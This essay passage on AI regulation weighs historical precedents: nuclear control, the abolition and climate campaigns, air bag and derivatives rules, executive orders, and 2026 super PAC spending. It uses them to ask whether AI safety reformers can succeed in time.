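Writers on AI policy draw conflicting lessons from several historical precedents, and they have used nuclear history alone in three ways. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares AI's likely effect on policy to the effect of nuclear weapons on geopolitics. Cimino cites the Atomic Energy Act as a normal example of federal law overriding state law. Bengio recalls the 1946 American plan to put the atomic bomb under international control, which failed within a year because neither side would leave the race first.

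People who compare AI with social causes disagree about whether a public campaign can work in time. Erik Hoel recommended the climate movement's methods of "panic, lobbying, and outrage". Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, expects that badly informed allies would overwhelm the safety advocates, citing the quarrel over data centers' water use. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK prefers the campaign against the British slave trade as a model because it changed public opinion quickly. That campaign still took 20 years to win its first major law, in 1807.

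The speed of AI progress is the strongest reason to doubt that the historical pattern applies. Regulators first proposed passive restraints in 1969, and Congress did not require air bags until 1991. Derivatives reform came 12 years after Brooksley Born raised her questions. Amodei argues that AI could go from a toy to something like a "country of geniuses" in the several years that Congress may take to act. If he is right, a victory that follows an early defeat, as on derivatives, would come too late. But fast progress also produces evidence sooner. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, came less than two years after Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

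National security gives the executive branch reasons and powers to act without Congress that it lacked in the earlier cases. This could produce controls quickly, but a later president could revoke them, as Trump revoked Biden's order. Even without a repeal, Trump's cybersecurity order of June 2026 retreated from stricter oversight, according to Broadband Breakfast.

The small number of frontier developers is a weaker reason. Reformers lost to the few dealers that dominated the swaps market but won against the few companies that made most American cars, so the number of companies does not seem decisive.

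Reformers also have more money than in most of the earlier cases. By Gage's count, safety and populist super PACs spent $44.4 million on the 2026 elections, against $27.9 million from the Tech Right. Baumgartner and colleagues found that outspending the other side hardly affects who wins, so this advantage may matter less than it appears to. The money also makes part of the coalition dependent on Anthropic, a company that the rules would bind. Calvin said Anthropic's draft bill made him "viscerally angry" (Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*), but groups that rely on the company's money may find it harder to voice such criticism.
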